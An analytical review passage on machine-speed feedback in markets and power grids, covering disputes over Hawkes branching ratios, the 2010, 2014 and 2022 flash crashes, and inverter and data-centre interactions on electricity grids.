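Shorter reaction times could make n seem to rise when it hasn't. In a simplified version of Hardiman and colleagues' model, n is always 1, and the share of triggered events that come more than 30 minutes after their trigger is (τ/1,800)^0.15, where τ is the shortest reaction time in seconds. If τ is one second, a 30-minute window misses about 32% of the triggered events, so n appears to be about 0.68. If τ is a hundredth of a second, the window misses only about 16%, and n appears to be about 0.84. Hardiman and colleagues tested this by simulating markets with n fixed at 1 and reaction times that shortened as in the real data. When they applied the 2012 method to these simulations, n appeared to rise much as Filimonov and Sornette had reported.

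On this account, automation sped up the existing dynamics without creating new ones. Bursts of trading were as inevitable in 1998 as in 2011, but by 2011 they could unfold much faster. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) gives this view some support. It reports that the probability of price jumps is much more stable than volatility, the typical size of price movements.

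### The dispute over calibration

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) argued in a reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, that the values near 1 were an artefact of how Hardiman and colleagues fitted the model. For example, a market can be busier on some days for outside reasons, and the fitted model can misclassify the extra activity as long chains of triggered events.

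A simple formula shows how large this error can be. n is approximately 1 − √(mean ÷ variance), where the mean and variance are those of event counts in many windows of equal length. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) introduced this kind of shortcut and reproduced the 2012 results with it. For independent events, the variance equals the mean, so n is 0. But if events are independent and windows average 100 events on half the days and 200 on the other half, the overall mean is 150 and the variance is 150 + 50², or 2,650. The formula then gives an n of 0.76, although no event triggered any other.

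Filimonov and Sornette found the same error with the full method. They simulated independent events at the E-mini's actual average rate for each day, so the true n was 0, but the fitted n was close to 1 for most of the period from 1998 to 2012. It stayed above 0.8 when they excluded days with very short trading hours.

Imprecise timestamps cause a similar error. The exchange sent price updates in packages, which on one day in 2002 arrived about a second apart on average. Hardiman and colleagues treated the timestamps as accurate to the millisecond, which can make the events in a package look like a burst. In a simulation with one package per second, this treatment gave an estimate of about 0.86 for n, whether the true value was 0.5 or 0.

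Reaction times would also have appeared to shorten as timestamps improved, even if traders were no faster. According to Filimonov and Sornette, the uncertainty in the timestamps fell from between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds to tens of milliseconds in the second half of 2009. Traders did become much faster over these years, but the data can't show precisely by how much.

Later work by Sornette's group supports the view that n is below 1. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the rate of outside events vary over time and strongly rejected criticality in the markets they studied. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, found that assuming a constant rate of outside events makes little difference in windows of up to two hours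 but can bias estimates of n by as much as 0.3 in windows that span days. This bias is a serious problem for the 2013 study, which used two-month periods and corrected only for the average pattern of activity within a day.

However, Hardiman and colleagues' explanation for the apparent rise doesn't require n to be 1. If n had stayed at, say, 0.8, short windows would still have missed more of the triggered events in 1998 than in 2010, provided that influence faded slowly enough. Sornette and colleagues found that n depends little on window length once the outside rate can vary, which suggests that short windows now miss little but doesn't show how much they missed when reactions were slower. Both sides agree that short-term feedback increased, but they disagree about whether the extra feedback was new or had previously taken longer to appear.

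Sornette and colleagues found that n appears higher at times of the trading day when automated decisions seem to dominate. This is the closest thing to a machine signature in this work. But those times also have little news and little trading based on the value of the assets, so the difference may be due more to market conditions than to who is trading.

### Can the shape of a price jump identify its cause?

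The branching ratio, n, describes a whole period, but researchers have also tried to classify individual price jumps. Filimonov and Sornette's 2012 study compared two large falls in the E-mini in spring 2010. On 27 April, after Standard & Poor's cut Greece's debt rating, n stayed within its normal range. During the Flash Crash of 6 May, it rose from about 0.72 to 0.95, and was already unusually high about 15 minutes before the peak. This suggests that n can help tell a self-generated crash from one caused by news, but two examples are too few to show how often n rises without a crash following.

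Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, using minute-by-minute prices for 300 New York Stock Exchange shares from 2015 to 2019. They defined a jump as a one-minute price change more than about four times its usual size, allowing for the time of day. They grouped jumps close together in time, excluded those that affected many shares at once, and compared the remaining clusters with Bloomberg news about each company. Of 106,680 clusters, 1,073, or about 1%, began close to a news report.

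On average, volatility rose abruptly after news and then fell quickly. In jumps without news, it began to rise up to 75 minutes beforehand and took longer to subside. The excess volatility fell roughly as t^−0.68 after news and t^−0.40 otherwise, so ten minutes after a jump it would be about 21% of its one-minute level with news and about 40% without. A Hawkes process close to criticality predicts this sort of difference, because a self-generated jump grows out of many smaller reactions, while one caused by news has no build-up.

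Individual jumps are much harder to tell apart than averages. Marcaccioli and colleagues fitted a statistical model to three measures of each jump's shape. Given one jump with news and one without, the model would pick out the one with news about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors are unavoidable, because news can leak before publication, causing a build-up, and a mistyped order or a faulty algorithm can move the price suddenly without any news.

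*Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) sorted 37,452 price jumps in US shares between 2015 and 2022 without using news labels. Wavelets are short wave-like functions that measure how a series varies at different timescales. The paper applied them to the hour before and the hour after each jump, then looked for the combinations of measurements that best distinguished the jumps from one another. The most important combination showed whether there was more activity before or after the jump.

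Only about 4.3% of these jumps came within three minutes of a news report, but about half had the lopsided shape associated with news. Aubrun and colleagues think their result differs from earlier work mainly because they kept jumps that affected a whole industry, which Marcaccioli and colleagues had removed. Some of these jumps followed events that were missing from the news data. On 24 September 2019, for example, 248 shares jumped in the same minute after the announcement of an impeachment inquiry into President Trump.

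Other joint jumps may spread from one share to another. The number of shares in a joint jump roughly follows a power law, as it would if jumps spread by contagion near criticality. If one company's share price jumps for no outside reason, traders in other shares may treat the jump as news. Those shares then move suddenly, with no build-up, even though the cause came from within the market. Whether a shock counts as external therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In a machine ecology, programs could respond to another program's unexpected action just as they would to news.

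These shapes can't identify machines. Marcaccioli and colleagues point out that very similar ones appear in Amazon book sales and YouTube views. Sales of a book that becomes popular by word of mouth rise gradually and decline slowly, while sudden publicity produces an abrupt peak. The shape can help show whether a burst came from inside or outside a system, but not whether the system is made up of people or machines. The market studies also used one-minute data, which can't show the build-up to a crash that lasts less than a second.

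### Are some extreme events a separate kind?

Sornette argues that some extreme events come from a different mechanism than ordinary ones and are too large or too common to fit the same distribution. He calls them "dragon-kings", and *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) presents examples from six systems. If interaction between machines added a separate mechanism, the resulting crashes might also not fit the distribution of ordinary ones.

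Researchers can look for dragon-kings by fitting a distribution to the great majority of events and checking whether extreme events are more frequent than it predicts. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) describes early work on stock-market drawdowns, which are losses from a peak to the next low. In that work, extreme drawdowns were 10 to 100 times as frequent as predicted by the distribution that fitted 99% of the data.

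Ratios like these can mislead when there are very few extreme events. If the fitted distribution predicts 0.1 events above some size and one occurs, that is ten times the expected number, but it would happen by chance about one time in ten. In *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon see clear evidence of dragon-kings in many systems but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence as inconclusive in several cases.

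A dragon-king stands out from a distribution that fits the other events well, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that a power law didn't fit the sub-second events as a group. Dragon-kings can also occur without high-frequency trading, since the early findings on drawdowns were published in 1998 and 2001, before it was common.

### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would compare the same system before and after automation. Ideally, it would also include similar systems still run by people, because a financial crisis or a change in trading rules could also alter the statistics. The records would have to show which participants were machines and which actions came from the same decision.

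Researchers should choose the signature, the method and how large a change would count as a success before they see the data. Otherwise they can try many statistics and report the one that changed. They should then test the method on simulated data for which they know the answer, including independent events whose rate varies from day to day. Filimonov and Sornette's simulations show that a model can pass a standard check of fit even when its result is completely false.

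Researchers should measure time by activity as well as by the clock, for example by treating every hundred price changes as one unit of time, however long they take. If automation only made the market faster, the patterns before and after automation should match when measured this way. But human response time is fixed in seconds, so if it causes the change that Johnson and colleagues reported, the change should stay near one second in both busy and quiet shares. If the change instead came after a similar number of price changes in each share, human response time would be a poor explanation. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing who was trading.

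Researchers would also have to run the same machines slowly, because a pattern that remained at slow speeds might be a signature of machines but not of ultrafast interaction. Finally, they could test whether the signature can be used to pick out the all-machine periods in new records with the labels hidden.

Hardiman and colleagues' study comes closest to this test in some respects, since it follows one contract through 14 years of increasing automation. It also uses a form of time rescaling, which replaces clock time with the number of events predicted by the model. If the model is right, the gaps between events should then follow the pattern for independent events. The largest difference between the observed and predicted distributions was 1.1 percentage points for the period checked in 1998 and 3.1 for the one in 2009, so the same type of model described both fairly well. But the study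 had no labels for the traders and no comparison market, and the dispute over calibration makes the values of n hard to trust.

Other studies meet different requirements. Bellia and colleagues' French data identify types of trader but cover only 2013, so they can't show a change over time. Cartlidge and Cliff knew who made each trade and varied the agents' speed, but their ten-minute runs were too short to estimate rare events well, and every market included people. The studies of earthquakes, book sales and online videos show that Hawkes models work in many settings outside finance, but these studies don't compare people with machines. A group of software agents under one operator might be easier to test than a market, because the operator could record every message, identify each sender and slow the agents down.

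## Do sub-second events spread to slower timescales?

Most ultrafast extreme events (UEEs) affect one share and attract no attention. Anyone who trades during one may get a bad price, but the rest of the market carries on. Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, write that many market participants no longer track these events because they are so frequent. UEEs would matter much more if they could set off crashes that last for minutes, or weaken a market over months, as Johnson and colleagues suspect.

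Some UEEs occur together. Braun and colleagues found UEEs in 4,962 separate seconds of 2007 and 2008, and 448 of those seconds contained more than one. This is unlikely to be coincidence, because even if all 5,529 events had fallen at random within the trading hours of a single month, only about 30 pairs would have shared a second. One event may have triggered another, but news, or an investor selling many shares at once, could also have caused both. The timestamps are precise only to the second, so the data don't establish which came first.

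### Did sub-second events contribute to the 2008 crisis?

Johnson and colleagues noticed that UEEs became much more common as the financial crisis of 2008 developed, and that the ten stocks with the most UEEs all belonged to financial institutions. They suggest a hidden link between the events and the crisis, like the one between tiny cracks and the failure of a metal part. Under repeated strain, the cracks form quickly and do no visible harm, but they can grow and join until the part breaks, perhaps years later. In the 2013 version of their paper, as quoted by Levine and colleagues, Johnson's group writes that there may be "a degree of causality" between cascades of UEEs and global instability.

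The analogy works only if UEEs leave lasting damage, as cracks do. That damage is unlikely to be lower share prices, because slightly more than half of the events Braun and colleagues found were upward spikes. Reduced liquidity is more plausible, since traders who lose money in a UEE may become less willing to post orders. Golub and colleagues found a wider gap between buying and selling prices in the minute after an event, but a minute is very short compared with a crisis that lasted for years.

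A simpler explanation is that the crisis caused the UEEs. When nobody knows what a bank is worth, traders post fewer orders, and thin order books make UEEs more likely. Banks were at the centre of the crisis, so their order books should have suffered most. Braun and colleagues' counts for the companies in the S&P 500 fit this explanation:

| Sector | Companies | UEEs per company, 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
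| Financials | 77 | 33.4 |
| Energy | 39 | 14.4 |
| Telecommunications | 7 | 12.1 |
| Materials | 31 | 11.7 |
| Utilities | 33 | 9.5 |
| Information technology | 65 | 7.5 |
| Consumer discretionary | 79 | 6.4 |
| Health care | 48 | 5.2 |
| Industrials | 61 | 4.5 |
| Consumer staples | 38 | 3.2 |

Some companies had far more events than their sector's average. Morgan Stanley had 717, more than a quarter of the financial sector's total. The other 76 financial companies averaged about 24, still far more than the average in any other sector. In utilities, the spread in the counts is so large that one company must have had at least 190 of the sector's 315 events.

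The definition of a UEE probably exaggerates the difference between banks and other companies, because cheap shares meet it more easily and bank shares became much cheaper during the crisis. Morgan Stanley's fell below $10 in October 2008, low enough for any quick run of ten one-cent ticks to count as a UEE. A bank's number of UEEs could therefore have jumped even if its share price kept moving in one-cent steps as before.

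The timing also favours the simpler explanation. Braun and colleagues' weekly counts surge at the end of September and in October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and more than a year after losses on American mortgages had begun to alarm investors. The largest burst of UEEs therefore can't have started the crisis. It could still have made the crisis worse, but weekly counts are too coarse to show whether it did, because thin order books, falling prices and UEEs all appear in the same few weeks. A better test would compare bank shares that were equally volatile and equally hard to trade, to see whether those with more UEEs became harder to trade over the following days.

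### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is much better documented. It centred on the E-mini, the futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used CFTC records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. Both the report and the paper describe a crash with several stages.

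At 2:32 p.m., when markets were already volatile and liquidity was falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading (HFT) firms were among the first buyers, but they don't hold large positions for long. The 16 HFT accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues identified rarely held more than 4,000 contracts combined, so they soon had to sell what they bought.

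HFT firms then began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. According to the SEC and CFTC, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, almost half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading could make the fund's program sell faster, because the program used high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, and the program's target is to sell about 9,000 in the next. If HFT firms pass another 50,000 among themselves, the target rises to 13,500, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.

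By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini's order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen by 5.1% since 2:32, nearly all of it in the last four and a half minutes. The futures exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

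The crash had already spread to shares. When the E-mini became cheap compared with the shares in its index, some traders bought the futures and sold the shares, which passed the selling pressure from one market to the other. According to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% for the day at its lowest point. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

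The five-second pause in the futures market did not stop the crash in shares. Some of the worst falls in share prices came after the futures had started to recover. Varma's *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* puts them at 2:48 or 2:49. It criticises the official explanation, that market makers had withdrawn from individual shares at about 2:45, for relying more on interviews than on data.

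### Who was responsible?

The fund's large order was only part of the selling. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. Kirilenko and colleagues found that "fundamental sellers", the accounts that sold far more than they bought over the day, often sold over 5,000 contracts a minute during the fall and between 10,000 and 20,000 around its lowest point.

Nanex, the data company that had catalogued the UEEs, rejected the official account. The trade magazine AI-CIO reports that Nanex blamed firms that aggressively resold contracts, not the fund, which the magazine names as Waddell & Reed. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* describes Nanex's alternative trigger, a sale of about $125 million of futures at 2:42, followed a tiny fraction of a second later by sales of more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds,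 which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. The Trade's *Mixed signals on 6 May* reports that Nanex's founder also disputed the regulators' claim that the fund's program had no price limit.

Later research partly supports Nanex. The brokerage Themis Trading quotes a paper by Albert Menkveld that used the fund's own records and found that the fund's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause. The fund could still have contributed indirectly, by leaving other traders with contracts they then had to sell.

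Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that HFT firms did not cause the crash but made it worse. The firms' trading patterns during the fall were almost the same as on the previous three days. On a normal day, an HFT firm that expects the price to fall sells to the last few buyers at the current price before slower traders can, then posts a new order at the next price. If it expects a rise, it does the opposite. This makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner. These effects mostly cancel when buying and selling are roughly balanced, but when nearly everyone is selling, they all push the price down, and market makers who have lost money have to sell too.

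This is the best available account of how millisecond behaviour can add up to a crash lasting minutes. It doesn't need a separate machine regime, because the firms reacted as they always did, but to unusually heavy selling. However, the trade records, though in the correct order, were timed only to the second, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure the millisecond reactions directly.

The links between markets may have helped at first, then done harm when they broke. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence of a breakdown in the trading that keeps futures and share prices in line. Sellers of futures could then rely only on buyers in the futures market, so the same sale lowered the price further. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, by one of the researchers, calls for closer monitoring of such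 trading. It compares a flash crash to an earthquake whose weaker first waves give people a few seconds to take shelter.

The fall took 13 minutes, long enough for a person to notice it and stop a program, but understanding it in time was harder. A confused trader's easiest option was to stop trading, which protected that trader but left even fewer buyers for everyone else.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

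A similar event occurred in the market for US government bonds, or Treasuries, one of the easiest markets in the world to trade in. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, then returned to 1.99% by 9:45. The *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other public bodies, found no single cause and no news that could explain the move.

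The inquiry had records that identified the participants and timed their orders to at least the millisecond. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer, accounted for more than half of the day's trading. Some of their programs kept offering to sell as the price rose, which probably helped prevent sudden price gaps. Others bought aggressively during the rise, adding to positions they already held. The firms' combined buying and selling largely cancelled out.

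The firms also posted smaller orders than usual, while banks asked for much worse prices or briefly stopped offering to sell. As a result, the number of waiting orders fell to about a fifth of its average for that time of day. Some traders switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand to reduce their risk. Trading continued without interruption at six to ten times its usual volume, but as in 2010, high volume was not a sign of good liquidity.

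The joint inquiry found no clear link with the opening of the stock market at 9:30. Levine and colleagues thought mini flash crashes in shares might provide one. They suggested that trading programs detected these crashes, treated them as a sign of danger and moved money from shares into Treasuries, which investors regard as safe.

To test this, they searched Nanex's records of three American exchanges for mini flash crashes between 9:30 and 9:33. They found 13, in 11 different shares. The same three minutes on the previous ten weekdays averaged 2.5, with a maximum of five. They also compared the 13 with every three-minute period in those ten days and calculated that the probability of so many was less than one in 100 million.

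That probability is misleading, because the curve behind it came mostly from quiet periods later in the day, 81% of which had no mini flash crashes. Mini flash crashes are most common near the start and end of the day, so the ten earlier openings are a fairer comparison. The opening minutes of 15 October also had about 730,000 trades, nearly twice the average for those openings. At the earlier rate of one event per 156,500 trades, that many trades would have produced about five events. Thirteen is still a lot, but 8 October had almost as many per trade (one per 64,000, compared with one per 56,000), and no Treasury crash followed.

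A bigger problem is that the number of waiting orders in the Treasury market fell sharply before the stock market opened, so the mini flash crashes can't have caused this early loss of liquidity. The fall came in the hour after disappointing retail sales figures came out at 8:30. Those figures, or wider worries about the economy, could have unsettled both markets.

The delay is also hard to explain. Twelve of the 13 mini flash crashes happened in the first minute, but the Treasury crash didn't begin until 9:33. Trading programs linked Treasury bonds and Treasury futures with a delay of only about five milliseconds, so two minutes is very long by comparison. A program might track a pattern over several minutes, but nobody has shown that any did.

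A rush from shares into Treasuries should also have left some investors holding many more Treasuries. The U.S. Treasury Department's report found only modest changes in each type of trader's holdings during those 12 minutes, but its data left out trades between banks and their clients, so it could have missed some of the buying. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show direct cause and effect, and that they didn't measure whether liquidity fell as the mini flash crashes occurred. Their study shows that an unusual number of mini flash crashes preceded one larger crash. To show that such bursts predict larger crashes, researchers would need to count how often they occur with no crash afterwards.

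### The European crash of 2 May 2022

A later crash in European shares began with a typing mistake. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The FCA, which fined Citigroup in 2024, found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the remaining $189 billion through to a program designed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on several European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

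The cause of this crash is clearer than in 2010 or 2014 because investigators could trace the selling to one order. People started and stopped the selling, but a program carried it out across many markets at once. The crash also happened on a public holiday in Britain, when trading elsewhere in Europe is often light. The FCA investigated the bank's controls, not how other firms' programs reacted, so its findings explain where the selling came from but not why prices fell so far.

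### When does a local event become a wide one?

Buying or selling pressure that continues for minutes is much more dangerous than a single large order. In the Goldman Sachs crash of October 2008, traders sold about $10 million of shares in less than 400 milliseconds, and the price recovered immediately. The fund in 2010 sold about $1.9 billion of futures over 13 minutes, so early buyers soon faced more selling. The pressure can also come from many programs, as it did in the Treasury market, where they bought because the price was rising.

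It also matters whether traders use the price to value other things. If Goldman's price falls on one exchange, traders can see from its prices on other exchanges that it is too low, so they have a reason to buy. There is no such independent check on the E-mini, because traders use it to judge what the whole stock market is worth. When it falls, they may lower their prices for hundreds of stocks, and this then seems to confirm that the fall was justified.

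Thin order books make both problems worse. Near the start of the Treasury crash, two traders bought futures covering $300 million and $210 million of bonds. The market regularly absorbed orders of that size without a large price move, but this time other traders did not fully replace the sell orders these purchases used up.

The last condition is that the traders who normally absorb price moves all withdraw at once. In Brogaard and colleagues' study, HFT firms absorbed extreme moves in a single share but added to extreme moves that affected several shares together, so a crash may become harder to stop once it has started to spread. People can also cause such a withdrawal. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (Svetlova, 2022) cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that users of AI trading tools may all switch them off at the same time if they become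 worried.

A UEE could meet these conditions if it occurred in a market like the E-mini while order books were already thin, but neither the 2010 nor the 2014 inquiry identified a UEE as the trigger. Researchers could look for smaller cases by comparing UEEs in index funds with UEEs in single shares, and by checking whether prices elsewhere were more volatile in the few minutes after a UEE than after equally volatile moments without one.

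## How do automatic controllers interact within a second on power grids?

Generators, solar plants and data centres on a power grid measure the voltage where they connect. Many of them react to a change within milliseconds, and each reaction alters the voltage that other devices measure. Trading programs affect one another through share prices in a similar way, but grids are easier to study because engineers know the equations that govern them and investigators can often establish which device acted first.

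### How a grid holds frequency and voltage

Grids carry alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. In a conventional power station, steam, gas or water drives a heavy rotor that turns in step with this frequency. If another station suddenly fails, the remaining rotors supply the missing power from their own motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. It falls at a rate of

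f × P / (2E)

where f is the frequency, P is the lost power and E is the energy stored in all the rotors. Suppose the rotors store 150,000 megawatt-seconds and a 1,000-megawatt (MW) station fails. The frequency then falls by about 0.17 hertz (cycles per second) each second. It would take about six seconds to drop from 50 to 49 hertz, the point at which European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. In that time, other power stations can raise their output. With half as much rotating mass, they would have three seconds.

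Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that voltage depends mainly on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in every cycle as magnetic and electric fields build up and collapse. Coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A transmission line does both. It absorbs more than it produces when heavily loaded but can produce more than it absorbs when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances, so each region needs its own voltage control. Conventional generators provide this control smoothly and automatically by adjusting the magnetic field of the rotor.

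### How an inverter follows the grid

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current with fast electronic switches. An inverter has no rotor, so its response to a disturbance depends on its software. Most inverters are "grid-following", and their main control loop has four steps:

1. The inverter measures the voltage at its connection point.
2. A part of the software called a phase-locked loop estimates the phase, meaning how far the voltage has got through its cycle. If the measured voltage is ahead of the estimate, the loop speeds the estimate up. If it is behind, the loop slows it down.
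3. The inverter injects current timed to match the estimate.
4. That current flows through the lines and transformers of the grid and changes the voltage at the connection point, which the inverter then measures again.

The fourth step hardly matters on a strong grid, where many generators are nearby. On a weak grid, such as at the end of a long line, the inverter's current has a large effect on the voltage it follows.

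A simple model shows the limit. Let V be the voltage at the strong end of the line, I the inverter's current and X the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), scaled so that normal voltage and full current both equal 1. In steady operation, the inverter's phase is ahead of the strong end by an angle δ, where

sin δ = X × I / V

At full current and normal voltage, an X of 0.2 gives an angle of about 12 degrees, and an X of 0.8 gives 53 degrees. If X is above 1, no angle satisfies the equation, so no software can keep the inverter in step at full output. A short circuit elsewhere can have the same effect by lowering V. With an X of 0.6, the angle is normally 37 degrees, but if V drops by half, sin δ would have to be 1.2, which is impossible.

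The control loop can become unstable well before that limit. Suppose the phase estimate runs slightly fast. The injected current then has a slightly higher frequency, which proportionally raises the voltage it produces across the line. The extra voltage makes the grid seem further ahead than it is, so the phase-locked loop speeds up again. The real grid voltage easily outweighs this effect on a strong grid, but may not on a weak grid with a fast loop. Engineers can slow the loop, but the inverter then takes longer to follow real changes in the grid.

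### The impedance-ratio test

To check for this kind of instability without simulating every device in detail, engineers can compare the impedance of the grid (Z_grid) with that of the inverter, including its software (Z_inv). Impedance describes how voltage and current are related at a given frequency.

A small disturbance in the current, i, changes the voltage by Z_grid × i, where Z_grid is the grid's impedance. The inverter, whose impedance is Z_inv, reacts by changing its current by −(Z_grid / Z_inv) × i, which changes the voltage again. Each trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance by −Z_grid / Z_inv. If the ratio has a size of 0.5, a disturbance of 100 becomes 50, then 25, and dies out. If its size is above 1 at some frequency and each reaction reinforces the last, the oscillation can grow until something disconnects or breaks. As a working rule, at any frequency where the two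 impedances are equal in size, their phases must differ by less than 180 degrees, with some margin. The full test, the Nyquist criterion, plots the ratio at all frequencies and checks that the curve doesn't circle the point −1. It assumes that the inverter would be stable on a perfect grid and that the grid would be stable without the inverter.

The ratio resembles the branching ratio used to study markets, since both describe how strongly one round of reactions feeds the next. But engineers can measure an inverter's impedance directly, by applying small test signals and recording the response. They don't need the inverter's code, which manufacturers often keep secret. The test's main weakness is that it covers only small disturbances, so engineers can't use it to predict what happens when a short circuit pushes a device past the point where it disconnects.

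In this test, as in Clack and colleagues' model of market makers, stability depends on how delays inside the loop compare with the pace of the loop, and human response time is not a factor.

### When controllers oscillate

One of the first serious cases occurred in south Texas in October 2009, when a fault left wind farms connected to the rest of the grid only through a long line with capacitors in series. Such capacitors cancel part of a line's reactance so that it can carry more power, but they also give the line a natural frequency. If they cancel half the reactance at 60 hertz, the line resonates at 60 × √0.5, or about 42 hertz. Near the resonant frequency, the turbines' fast controls acted like a negative resistance, adding energy to the oscillation instead of absorbing it. The currents grew within a fraction of a second and damaged both turbines and capacitors.

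Wind farms can also oscillate on a grid without series capacitors, as they did in July 2015 on a weak grid in Hami, in western China. The oscillation reached a coal-fired power station hundreds of kilometres away, where it matched a frequency at which the generators' shafts naturally twist, and protective equipment shut generators down. Bialek gives another example from northern Scotland, where wind farms dominate the grid. Voltage oscillations started and stopped there in 2021 for no apparent reason.

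Changing the software can be enough to prevent these oscillations. In 2019, the Australian Energy Market Operator halved the permitted output of five solar farms in a weak part of the grid because of the risk of oscillations. It lifted the limit in 2020, after engineers changed the inverters' settings.

A more general remedy is the grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency, much as a generator does, and adjusts them gradually to share the load with other sources. In *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, Maio recommends these inverters because they can damp oscillations and help control voltage. But they still depend on software, and their electronics can't supply the very large currents that a conventional generator delivers during a short circuit.

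### Solar plants that disconnected together

Controllers can also cause trouble by all doing the same thing at once. In August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused short circuits on several transmission lines. The grid's protective equipment cleared the short circuits correctly, but after one of them, solar plants lost about 1,200 MW of output. Many of their inverters had wrongly detected a dangerous fall in frequency.

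A short circuit can make the phase of the local voltage jump. If the phase jumps back by 20 degrees, an inverter that calculates frequency over a single cycle will register a false drop of 3.3 hertz, from 60 to 56.7. This would make inverters disconnect if they are set to do so immediately below 57 hertz. The frequency of the whole grid can't fall that far in a sixtieth of a second, because the generators' rotors are too heavy to slow down that quickly. A short delay before disconnecting would prevent the mistake.

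Solar plants continued to lose output after that flaw was fixed. Near Odessa, Texas, they lost more than 1,000 MW after a grid fault in May 2021, and again after another in June 2022. The plants disconnected or cut their output for a wider mix of reasons than before, including phase-locked loops that lost synchronism with the grid. Each type of inverter had its own sensitivities, and some showed up only during real faults.

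In these cases, one fault reached all the plants within milliseconds, and their similar settings produced similar responses without the plants needing to react to one another. Trading programs may likewise sell together on the same news.

### Data centres that left the grid

Data centres now cause similar events on the demand side. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and then tries to switch it back on. This fault was permanent, so every retry caused another short circuit. NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, counted six short circuits in 82 seconds in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage in the area to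 between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres have batteries that take over during such dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also had a control scheme that counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid with it and stayed off for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, without the utility's equipment disconnecting any of it. The loss raised the voltage to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitors to bring it down.

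The retries and the counters both worked as designed, but NERC attributes most of the loss to their combination, which nobody had planned for. If the utility had spaced its rounds of retries more than a minute apart, counters with the typical setting would not have reached three. The sequence lasted 16 seconds, long enough for an attentive person to notice several alarms, but it surprised grid operators because they hadn't anticipated that data centres would behave this way.

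A much larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026, after a power line's conductor came loose from its fitting. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes a preliminary timeline from the local utility, Dominion. The line first disconnected at 07:56:09. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW left the grid 24 seconds later, and a second group drawing 1,099 MW left 67 seconds after that. The net loss was about 3,870 MW, or about 60% of the combined peak demand of the area's two main data-centre clusters. The frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, twice as far above normal as in 2024.

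PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, says the first wave caused the second. In its account, when the first data centres left the grid, less power flowed, the voltage rose, and other data centres left because it was too high. If so, this was a chain reaction, because the second group was responding to the effects of the first. But some sites may have been reacting to voltage dips from the utility's final attempts to switch the line back on, at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30. The second wave came ten seconds after the last attempt. Records from individual data centres should show whether each site transferred because of high voltage, low voltage or a counter.

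POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by a data-centre power engineer, argues that these data centres act together because the industry copied its designs from one campus to the next. The settings made sense for each site, because switching to a battery costs almost nothing compared with losing the computers. This is a form of strategy crowding, but the simplicity or speed of the controllers contributed little to it.

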